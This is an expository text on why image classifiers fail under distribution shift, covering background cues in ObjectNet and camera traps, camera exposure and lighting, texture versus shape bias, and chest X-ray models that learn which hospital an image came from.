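ImageNet's pictures usually show one main object, often close up, but many ObjectNet pictures contain several. A network that labels a picture of a hammer on a bed as "bed" has identified an object that is there. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) argued that Barbu and colleagues had mixed up two tasks, finding an object in a scene and naming it. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures from the shared classes and gave the networks only the contents of the box.

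Cropping the pictures to the boxes raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points over the published figures. The gain was larger, at 20 to 30 points, when Borji ran his own program on both the whole pictures and the boxes. His scores for whole pictures were lower than the published ones, possibly because he didn't average the networks' answers over altered copies of each picture. Bananas were an extreme case, with accuracy rising from 26.9 to 70.3 per cent. Even if cropping added 30 points to the published scores, accuracy would still be at least 15 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

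Cropping removes competing objects as well as the unfamiliar background, and it makes the labelled object larger in the frame. The gain from cropping therefore does not measure how much the networks relied on background.

In a smaller experiment, Borji trained separate networks on whole pictures, on boxes cropped around the objects, and on objects cut out and placed on a dark background. He used 70 training pictures for each of ten classes from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Tested on new pictures of the same kind they had trained on, the networks scored 66.9, 78.0 and 80.3 per cent respectively. On balance, the surroundings lowered accuracy here, even though the network had trained with them. With only 300 test pictures, the gap between boxes and cut-outs could be luck, but the gap between boxes and whole pictures is probably real.

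Borji also found pictures in ObjectNet with the wrong label, and others that he thought most people would recognise only after a careful look. Some classes, such as bath towels and dish towels, are easy to confuse. The pictures that ResNet-152 got wrong with high confidence generally looked difficult to him too. This was his own impression of selected examples, but it suggests that part of the remaining gap is due to pictures that are hard for people as well.

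### Objects at odd angles

A test in *Objaverse* (2022), a large collection of 3D computer models, shows each object from 12 random directions against a plain background in ImageNet's average colour. The classifier was right about at least one of the 12 views much more often than it was right about a single view. *Objaverse* attributes this difference to ImageNet's photographers, who usually photograph objects from the front and the right way up. However, part of the difference would appear even if all the views were equally easy, because a classifier with 12 attempts will sometimes succeed by luck.

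Failing to recognize an upside-down chair is a different fault from relying on the dining room around it. Like the classifier trained only on racing cars, a network trained only on front views of chairs may not have learned what their undersides look like, even if it uses no cues unrelated to the object.

ObjectNet therefore shows that ImageNet accuracy greatly overstated how well these networks would do in ordinary homes. The reasons are much less clear, because the published breakdown cannot separate the effects of unusual views, clutter, some bad labels and perhaps a reliance on seeing objects in their usual rooms.

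### Wildlife cameras and their backgrounds

Biologists monitor animals with camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when something warm or moving sets them off. Every picture from one camera shows nearly the same rocks and bushes. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used pictures from these cameras to test whether a classifier could recognise the same species at a new location.

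Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 randomly selected cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 classes of animal such as bobcat, coyote and bird. They kept the area small so that the animals and plants would be similar throughout. Nine of the cameras, chosen at random, provided test pictures from new locations, and a tenth provided pictures for validation. At the other ten, pictures from even days went into training and pictures from odd days into the test set for familiar locations. They alternated the days because the vegetation and the mix of species change with the seasons, so testing on a later part of the year would have added a second kind of shift.

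The classifier was Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained first on ImageNet and then on the animal pictures. The table gives its error rates on pictures of animals. A camera takes up to five pictures each time something triggers it. The last two rows use a lenient score that counts the whole series as correct if the network classifies any one picture correctly.

| What the network received | Error at familiar locations (%) | Error at new locations (%) |
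|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1 | 41.0 |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1 | 19.6 |
| Whole picture, best of a series | 14.9 | 28.7 |
| Cropped picture, best of a series | 5.5 | 12.1 |

The error rate about doubled at new locations in every row. In an earlier version of the experiment, the classifier also had to recognise empty pictures, which might have encouraged it to learn each camera's background. But removing these pictures and retraining the network barely changed the error at new locations.

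### How a fixed background becomes a cue

Each camera photographs its own mix of species, so recognising the location narrows down the animal. Suppose a blurred shape fits a coyote twice as well as a bobcat, but this camera has photographed nine bobcats for every coyote. By Bayes' rule, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{bobcat} \mid \text{picture})}{P(\text{coyote} \mid \text{picture})} = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{9}{1} = 4.5$$

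A network that has learned to associate the rocks with bobcats will therefore usually be right when it labels a picture from this camera "bobcat". The held-out pictures from odd days show the same rocks, so the association works on them too. At a new camera, the background either doesn't help identify the animal or resembles a familiar background and misleads the network. Like grass for cows, the cue is useful in some places, and it even improves the results for a biologist who will only ever use these ten cameras.

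The new locations were chosen at random, not for difficulty, so this is better evidence of a dataset quirk than ObjectNet provides. Beery and colleagues also report that the overall proportions of the species were similar at the familiar and new locations. With only nine new locations, though, some could have been harder by chance. Training another network on images from those nine locations and testing it on other images from them would have shown whether they were.

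It is less certain that the background is responsible. Cropping cut the difference in error between familiar and new locations from 22.0 to 11.4 percentage points, but the increase relative to the error at familiar locations grew from 115 to 140 per cent. Cropping also makes small animals easier for a network to detect, and it leaves some background in the image. The locations also differ in lighting, since some cameras use infrared at night and others a white flash, and in the distances and angles at which animals pass. The experiment shows that the network learned something specific to its training locations, and the background is probably part of it.

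### Recognising species on another continent

Larger models have not solved this problem. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) took a CLIP model with an adapter, a small trainable part that adjusts a finished model to a new task, and trained the adapter on pictures from the Serengeti in Africa. The model was 84.77 per cent accurate on pictures from the Serengeti, but 16.17 per cent accurate on the American pictures from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*.

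Moving to a new region is a more severe test than moving to another camera in the same region. The species change along with the backgrounds, so the model also has to name animals that were not in its African training set. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) blamed both changes for the sometimes catastrophic losses in new regions. They recommended using a general detector to find the animals, then training a classifier on a small number of labelled local pictures. This is practical, but the classifier has then trained on pictures from the region where people will use it.

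Santamaria and colleagues tried to reduce the loss without any American training pictures by using written descriptions. One model describes the animal in the picture, and a language model describes what each species looks like. The program converts the picture and all the descriptions into lists of numbers that it can compare. If $W$ measures how well the picture itself matches a species and $Q$ measures how well the description of the picture does, the final score is

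$$S = \alpha W + (1-\alpha)Q$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The idea is that a phrase such as "spotted coat and short tail" means the same in front of any background. Santamaria and colleagues report that their method improves the accuracy of BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for plants, animals and fungi, by 30 per cent under this shift. The improvement is consistent with a harmful dependence on background, but it is not proof. The model that writes the descriptions learned from a great many other pictures, and this extra knowledge could account for some of the gain.

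### Photographing a screen in a dark room

In the tank story, the network learned the lighting instead of the object. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) tested how much lighting and exposure affect real networks in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They built a dark room with a large screen, a camera and two ceiling lamps, displayed 2,000 pictures from 200 ImageNet classes on the screen, and photographed each one many times with the lamps on and off. The resulting 202,000 photographs make up ImageNet-ES, where ES stands for environment and sensor.

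The researchers varied three camera settings. ISO is the sensor's sensitivity to light, and raising it makes the picture brighter but noisier. Shutter speed determines how long light reaches the sensor, and aperture is the size of the opening in the lens. The test set uses 1,000 of the original pictures. The researchers photographed each one 54 times, once for every combination of three ISO values, three shutter speeds, three apertures and two states of the lamps. They took another ten photographs of each on automatic exposure, five with the lamps on and five with them off.

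The table gives the accuracy of seven of the eleven models Baek and colleagues tested. ResNet and EfficientNet are convolutional networks, and the others are transformers. OpenCLIP is a public version of CLIP. The last column gives the accuracy with the best combination of camera settings.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Original picture (%) | Automatic exposure (%) | All manual settings (%) | Best setting (%) |
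|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 87.6 | 41.1 | 54.3 | 83.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 12 | 88.3 | 62.0 | 66.2 | 86.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 88 | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 632 | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 1,100 | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

Every model did worse on the photographs taken with automatic exposure than on the original pictures. Eight of the eleven even did worse with automatic exposure than on average over all the manual settings, even though some of those settings make the picture very dark or very bright. Baek and colleagues point out that camera makers design automatic exposure to suit human viewers, not classifiers. The camera may also have misjudged the exposure because it was photographing a bright screen in a dark room. If so, automatic exposure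 would do less harm in ordinary scenes.

The camera settings affected accuracy more than the lamps did. With automatic exposure, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the model. With one of the manual settings, it changed accuracy by as much as 18.2 points. But ResNet-50 scored about 79 per cent with the best camera settings, whether the lamps were on or off, and about 5 per cent with the worst.

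### A small network with a well-adjusted camera

EfficientNet-B0 scored 83.8 per cent with the best camera settings, while OpenCLIP-h, which has about 120 times as many weights, scored 79.1 per cent with automatic exposure. Baek and colleagues conclude that researchers may have put too much effort into improving models and too little into giving them good pictures.

The comparison favours the small network, because the camera was adjusted only for that network. With its own best settings, OpenCLIP-h scored 94.7 per cent, the same as on the original pictures. Baek and colleagues also chose the best settings by accuracy on the test photographs themselves, the kind of selection that causes adaptive overfitting. They chose among a few dozen combinations, each tested on at least 1,000 photographs, so this can have inflated the scores by a few points at most. Most of EfficientNet-B0's 32-point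 gain over automatic exposure must therefore be real. But a camera in ordinary use would have to find good settings for each scene without access to the correct labels.

Low accuracy on a nearly black photograph is not evidence of a quirk, because the photograph no longer contains enough information to identify the object. Baek and colleagues say that some of their photographs have lost essential features of the object, but they also show examples in which the network did best with settings that made the photograph look washed out to a person, and worst with settings that made it look clearer. If missing information were the only problem, people and networks should mostly have trouble with the same photographs. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers picked the examples by eye and did not measure how well people recognise the photographs.

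Their training experiment is stronger evidence that the networks had learned from a narrow range of exposures. They first fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures. Adding heavy digital editing to the training pictures raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C, a test of digitally blurred, darkened and otherwise damaged pictures, from 51.0 to 57.4 per cent. Accuracy on the photographs of the screen hardly changed, going from 49.6 to 49.1 per cent, but it rose to 55.8 when the researchers instead replaced half of the training pictures with photographs from the dark room. Training on similar photographs helped, so the test photographs were not impossibly hard. But the training and test photographs came from the same screen and camera, so part of the gain may be specific to this equipment.

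Photographers choose camera settings to suit their subjects, so a classifier could use exposure as a shortcut to the class. The experiment shows sensitivity to exposure but does not test whether this shortcut causes it. Such sensitivity can also develop when exposure is unrelated to the label.

The screen is the main limitation, as Baek and colleagues acknowledge. A lamp shining on a real mug creates highlights and shadows that depend on the mug's shape, whereas a lamp shining on a picture of a mug adds light to a flat, glowing surface. In a real scene, aperture also affects how much is in focus, and shutter speed affects how much moving objects blur. In this room, both settings mainly change the brightness, because the pictures are flat and still.

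### Rendered lamps and real nights

Computer graphics can vary the light that falls on an object. In *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021) rendered three-dimensional models of ten kinds of object. They trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on 1,000 pictures of each kind under normal light, then tested it under light of different strengths and colours, from candle-like orange to blue. Its accuracy fell quickly as the light became less like the training light. Only the illumination differed by design, so this is clean evidence that a network trained under one kind of light can come to depend on it.

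Lengyel and colleagues then added a first layer that responds to edges in a way that does not depend on the strength of the light. Let $E$ be the brightness at a point and $E_x$ the rate at which brightness changes from left to right. An ordinary edge detector measures $E_x$, which halves if the light halves. The new layer measures

$$W_x = \frac{E_x}{E}$$

and similar ratios for colour and for the vertical direction. If the light becomes $k$ times as strong, $E_x$ and $E$ are both multiplied by $k$, which cancels out. An edge between surfaces with brightness 100 and 80 becomes one between 50 and 40 when the light halves, and the difference is still one fifth of the brighter side. Networks with this layer stayed much more stable as the light changed.

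The researchers also built a dataset of real photographs in ten classes, with daytime pictures for training and separate day and night test sets. The ordinary network scored 80.4 per cent by day and 48.3 at night. With the new layer, it scored 81.5 by day and 59.7 at night.

The day and night test sets contain different photographs, some from different source collections, so the drop of 32 points is not due to light alone. Night photographs may also be noisier or show objects in other surroundings. The new layer recovered about 11 of these points without any night-time training pictures and without doing worse on the day photographs. This avoidable third of the drop probably came from the network's sensitivity to brightness. The rest could come from shortcuts, lost detail or other differences between the photographs.

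The ordinary network in this comparison also benefited from a more familiar method, training on pictures with random changes of brightness, contrast and colour. Without these changes, it scored only 36.0 per cent at night, while the network with the new layer scored 53.6 per cent.

Making a network ignore more aspects of light does not always improve it. Lengyel and colleagues tried other versions of the layer that also ignore shadows and shading, or the colour of the light. These versions did worse at night because they cannot detect edges between surfaces with little colour, and they amplify noise in dark areas. Even the best version discards some colour information that could help identify an object.

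### Training a network to recognise the light

In *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and taught a network to keep track of lighting. They reasoned that people may see objects as stable partly because the brain estimates the light in a scene and corrects for it.

Their training pictures came from a virtual house, rendered at about 100,000 positions with ten kinds of lighting each. They used contrastive learning, which needs no object labels. It adjusts the network so that pictures that belong together have similar features and other pictures have different ones. One part of the network's output learned to group views of the same place, and another part learned to group pictures with the same lighting. The total loss was

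$$L = L_{\text{content}} + \alpha L_{\text{light}}$$

with $\alpha = 1$ in the main experiment. Zhu and colleagues then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its features to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 21.70 per cent, compared with 20.23 for a network trained only to group places. Both figures are low because the network had learned from one small virtual world.

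The results on ExDark, a collection of photographs taken in poor light, are more relevant to robustness. Accuracy in recognising objects rose only from 28.7 to 28.9 per cent, a difference no larger than the uncertainty of either figure. Accuracy in recognising the type of lighting rose from 50.1 to 52.8 per cent. When the researchers used only the features that represented content, object accuracy was 29.9 per cent. The network had learned something about lighting, but this did little to help it recognise objects in the dark.

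Zhu and colleagues also replaced the rendered lighting with simple edits to brightness, contrast and colour. The gains were then no larger than the variation between repeated runs. This agrees with the experiment in the dark room, where digital editing was a poor substitute for real changes in exposure.

### Whether different designs fail on the same pictures

*ImageNet-X* (2022), by Idrissi and colleagues, examined whether these weaknesses depend on a model's architecture. Human annotators marked each picture in ImageNet's validation set for sixteen factors that can make an object look unusual for its class, including its pose, its background and the lighting. The researchers compared the mistakes of 2,200 models. The models had trouble with the same factors whether they were convolutional networks or transformers, and whether or not they were trained with labels. Altering the training pictures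 improved results for some factors but could make others worse. Heavy random cropping, for example, made small objects harder to recognise.

The models may share weak points because they learned from similar photographs, in which unusual poses and dim light are rare. Such pictures may also be harder for any system. *ImageNet-X* cannot easily distinguish these explanations because its annotators described existing photographs rather than changing one factor at a time. A picture with an unusual background may also show an unusual object.

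The dark-room photographs are a more controlled comparison, and every design lost accuracy on them too, but by very different amounts. On automatic exposure, DINOv2-g lost 10 points and ResNet-50 lost 54. Baek and colleagues also tested a second ResNet-50, trained on a larger version of ImageNet with heavily altered pictures, and it lost 34. The two ResNets have the same architecture, so the 20-point difference between them must come from their training.

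## Does a network recognise texture or shape?

Fur is a real feature of cats, but a classifier that recognised cats only by their fur would fail on a bronze statue or a line drawing of a cat, which people recognise easily. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) depend more on an object's texture or its shape. They defined texture as a pattern that is statistically the same all over, such as elephant skin or a shelf full of bottles, and shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form.

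Geirhos and colleagues first removed the texture by turning photographs of objects into black silhouettes or line drawings. Four networks trained on ImageNet did much worse on these than people did. But silhouettes are unlike almost anything in ImageNet, so the networks might have done badly because the pictures were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore made pictures that look more like photographs and combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another.

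### A cat with elephant skin

They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. They kept only pictures that all four networks classified correctly. A style-transfer program then combined the pictures in pairs, adjusting the pixels of an image until a trained network's features matched the layout of one picture and the small-scale patterns of the other.

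The best-known example combines the shape of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. ResNet-50 classified the original cat photograph as "tabby cat", with a probability of 71 per cent. It classified the combined image as "Indian elephant", with 64 per cent, and its next two predictions were a lemur and a black swan.

Ten people looked at 1,280 of these images for a fraction of a second each and clicked on one of 16 icons. The networks classified the same images. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few images whose shape and texture came from the same category, then calculated the shape bias:

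$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

$N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the shape, and $N_{\text{texture}}$ is the number that match the texture. The formula ignores all other answers, which can be a large share. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) describes a ResNet-50 that named the shape in 11.7 per cent of the images and the texture in 48.4 per cent. Its shape bias is 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5 per cent, which leaves out the other 40 per cent of its answers.

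People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. A network trained on Open Images, another large photograph collection, also favoured texture, so the preference is not limited to networks trained on ImageNet.

The human figure probably exaggerates the difference. Geirhos and colleagues asked another ten people to ignore the shapes and name the textures, and these people still mostly chose the shape. The researchers concluded that people find it very hard to ignore shape. But Hermann and colleagues calculated from the same data that these people named the right texture only 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing, so many of the textures may have been unrecognisable to people, though not to the networks.

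### Training on restyled photographs

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the preference for texture comes from the design of the networks by keeping the architecture and changing the training images. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, mostly preserves the outlines, but texture no longer helps to predict the label.

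A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the one trained on ordinary ImageNet. The researchers used different style-transfer methods for the training and test pictures, so the network could not have done well just by getting used to the effects of one method.

The two networks have the same layers and number of weights, so convolution does not prevent a network from using shape. Ordinary ImageNet may require little use of shape. Geirhos and colleagues also tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only add up evidence from small patches. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right label among its top five answers for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. When the researchers trained and tested both on restyled pictures, the BagNet scored 10.0 per cent and the ResNet-50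 scored 79.0 per cent.

Geirhos and colleagues also report an unexpected gain in robustness, which they attribute to the preference for shape. The network trained on restyled pictures was more accurate than the ordinary one on pictures with noise and several other distortions, but less accurate on blurred pictures. Its average error on ImageNet-C was slightly higher than the ordinary network's (77.3 compared with 76.7). Training on ordinary and restyled pictures together reduced the error to 69.3. The benefit may therefore come from more varied training pictures rather than the preference for shape.

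### Cropping, the training task and the architecture

Restyled paintings are an extreme change to the data. Hermann and colleagues instead examined which parts of ordinary training favour texture. They first trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, which is further evidence that these designs can learn shape.

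Augmentation, the random alteration of pictures during training, had the largest effect. Standard ImageNet training cuts a random piece out of each picture, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area, and enlarges it. A small piece of a cat may show fur but no outline. When Hermann and colleagues cropped pictures around the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. They then went back to random crops and added other changes one at a time, so each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above.

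| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Random colour changes | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| Random blur | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| Random noise | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| Crops of at least 64 per cent of the picture | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| Altering 75 per cent of pictures, not 50 | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| Training three times as long | 62.2 | 71.1 |

The last network classified 38.3 per cent of the cue-conflict images by shape, up from 11.7, so its higher score comes partly from recognising more shapes. But its accuracy on ImageNet was 5.5 points lower. Some of the texture it stopped using had helped it classify ordinary photographs. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) continues this work with training modelled on how human vision develops.

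The training task had a smaller effect. A ResNet-50 trained to tell how far a picture had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent for one trained on labels. SimCLR, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same picture, gave 37.0 per cent. But training on labels with SimCLR's alterations gave 40.4 per cent, so the alterations probably mattered more than the task.

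Architecture also had little effect. When Hermann and colleagues replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, its shape bias was 20.2 per cent, compared with 23.2 for the original. But each position in this network could draw only on a small neighbourhood, so the result may not apply to vision transformers, in which every patch can draw on the whole image.

A network can also contain information about shape that has little influence on its answers. Hermann and colleagues froze an ordinary ResNet-50 and trained a linear classifier on its features to name the shape in cue-conflict images. The classifier's accuracy was 66.2 per cent, compared with 80.9 per cent for naming the texture.

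### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that cue-conflict images are a poor way to measure what a network relies on. The supposed textures also contain colours and pieces of outline. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so there is more of it than in a normal photograph. People gave their answers by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. More generally, the cue a network follows when two cues conflict need not be the one it depends on when they agree.

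Burgert and colleagues instead weakened or removed one cue at a time from 800 ImageNet pictures in the same 16 categories. They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and converted the pictures to greyscale to remove colour. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from an alphabetical list of names.

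The table gives the accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of the accuracy on the originals.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
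| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28 per cent when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. With modern training, which alters the images in more varied ways and runs for longer, the same architecture kept 62 per cent when local shape was disrupted. The vision transformer kept about the same share, so attention is not necessary for the improvement. EfficientNet kept only 24 per cent despite its own advanced training, so architecture may still matter.

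Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by drawing only the seams onto unshuffled pictures. With an 8 by 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the seams alone and 0.07 with the full shuffle. The seams might therefore explain up to about half of the loss, although they also interrupt some real contours. Modern training often erases or replaces parts of pictures, which could make a network less sensitive to such damage.

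### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on five medical datasets and five satellite datasets. Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets, which include images of blood cells and skin. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which have no colour. Compared with networks trained on everyday photographs, the satellite networks lost much more accuracy when texture was removed and less when the pictures were shuffled.

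These networks all have the same architecture, so the differences must come from the images and labels. The differences also make sense, because a dye can distinguish types of cell, and farmland seen from above has a characteristic texture but no fixed outline. Relying on colour or texture is not necessarily a fault in these tasks.

### How one network can get both results

A ResNet-50 can favour texture in the cue-conflict test and still depend more on shape in ordinary photographs. Suppose a network gives each label points for evidence and picks the label with the highest total. In a photograph of a cat, the shape earns "cat" 5 points and the fur earns it 2, while accidental resemblances earn the best wrong label 3. The network would still answer "cat" without the fur, but not without the shape. In the cue-conflict image, elephant skin covers the whole frame. If that is three times the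 area of the cat, and points for texture grow with area, the skin earns "elephant" 6 points, which beats the 5 for the cat's shape.

| Image | Cat | Elephant | Best other label | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph | 7 | 0 | 3 | Cat |
| Texture removed | 5 | 0 | 3 | Cat |
| Shape removed | 2 | 0 | 3 | Wrong |
| Cat shape, elephant skin everywhere | 5 | 6 | 3 | Elephant |
| Cat shape, elephant skin inside the outline only | 5 | 2 | 3 | Cat |

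By removing cues, one would conclude that this network relies on shape. On the standard cue-conflict image, it chooses texture.

The background seems to matter in real networks too. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture outside the object from cue-conflict images. This raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on restyled pictures had raised it on the standard images. But the background may not explain the whole preference for texture. When Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture on a white background, the networks still preferred texture, though less strongly.

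Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the ratio doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that recognises 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. They built a new test with clearer pictures, in which ten categories are easy to recognise by shape and ten others by texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 means no preference. The new figure also depends on which categories they chose, so it isn't neutral either.

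### Comparing equal amounts of damage

The suppression test also has a problem, because its alterations are not equally severe. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18 per cent of the shape. A network could lose more accuracy from shuffling just because shuffling removes more.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each picture with hand-designed features and calculated $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage from an alteration is then

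$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. It is 0 if the categories are as easy to separate as before. They compared blur, which weakens texture, with a distortion that bends the picture and so disrupts its shape. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blur. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

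The two results may be compatible. Blur also weakens the edges that define an ear or a wheel, and it removed about 43 per cent of shape by one of Jiang and colleagues' measures. Bending a picture moves these parts but leaves many of them recognisable. A network that relied on local shape could therefore do badly on both shuffled and blurred pictures. The SDI also depends on the chosen features, which may not capture the information a trained network uses.

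### A preference for local detail

Convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training depend heavily on small-scale detail, whether one calls it texture or local shape, and less than people do on how the parts fit together. This is a narrower claim than that classifiers see texture and not objects, which is too strong. The BagNets show how well a network can classify ImageNet pictures using such detail alone. The basic ResNet-50 lost only 17 per cent of its accuracy when pictures were cut into nine pieces, though people lost just 3 per cent. Changes to the training alone can weaken or reverse the preference for small-scale detail, so it is not built into convolution.

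Relying on texture is also a different fault from relying on the background, such as the rocks behind a bobcat. Skin texture is part of the elephant, so a classifier that uses it will work wherever the skin is visible. It becomes a problem when the texture is missing, as in a drawing. Hermann and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 recognised 22.4 per cent of sketches of ImageNet's classes. Their most shape-biased version, with a shape bias of 62.2 per cent, recognised 30.5 per cent, so a preference for shape recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost on sketches.

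## Chest X-rays and the hospital they came from

A chest X-ray contains details that are not part of the patient. Technicians place a metal marker in the frame to show left or right, and scanners and file processing vary between hospitals. Hospitals also treat different mixes of patients, so a network that recognises the hospital can narrow down the diagnosis, much as one that recognises a camera trap's location can narrow down which animal is in the picture.

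### Pneumonia detectors at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai and one in Indiana. They trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both. They kept each patient's X-rays in the same split, so the network could not do well on the test by recognising individual patients.

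The score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai test | NIH test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
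| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. Networks trained on a single hospital scored about the same on these separate sets, so training on both had hardly improved the network's ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones within either hospital.

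### A model that knows only the hospital

The rate of pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai and 1.2 per cent at NIH. These are the numbers of X-rays in the full collections:

| | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 | 27,881 |
| NIH | 1,353 | 110,767 |

Suppose a model ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a high score and every NIH X-ray a low one. Let $a$ be the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai and $b$ the share of the others that do. The model ranks a pair correctly if the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and it ties if both are from the same hospital. Its AUC is

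$$a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}$$

$a$ is 14,515 / 15,868, or 0.915, and $b$ is 27,881 / 138,648, or 0.201, so the AUC is 0.857. Zech and colleagues tried such a model on their actual test set and got 0.861, higher than any of their networks scored within a single hospital.

The same counts help to explain the 0.931. In about 73 per cent of pairs, the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. Both are from Mount Sinai in 18.4 per cent of pairs and both from NIH in 6.8 per cent. If a network ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, and did as well within each hospital as the jointly trained network did, its AUC would be

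$$0.731 \times 1 + 0.184 \times 0.805 + 0.068 \times 0.733 \approx 0.929$$

This is very close to the measured score. The network apparently ranked nearly all the Mount Sinai pneumonia cases above nearly all the healthy NIH patients, and did so far more reliably than it could recognise pneumonia within one hospital.

Some of that separation may reflect real differences between the patients. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for people too ill to go to the radiology department. The network trained only on Mount Sinai X-rays could not have learned that pneumonia was rarer elsewhere, but it still scored 0.862 on the pooled test.

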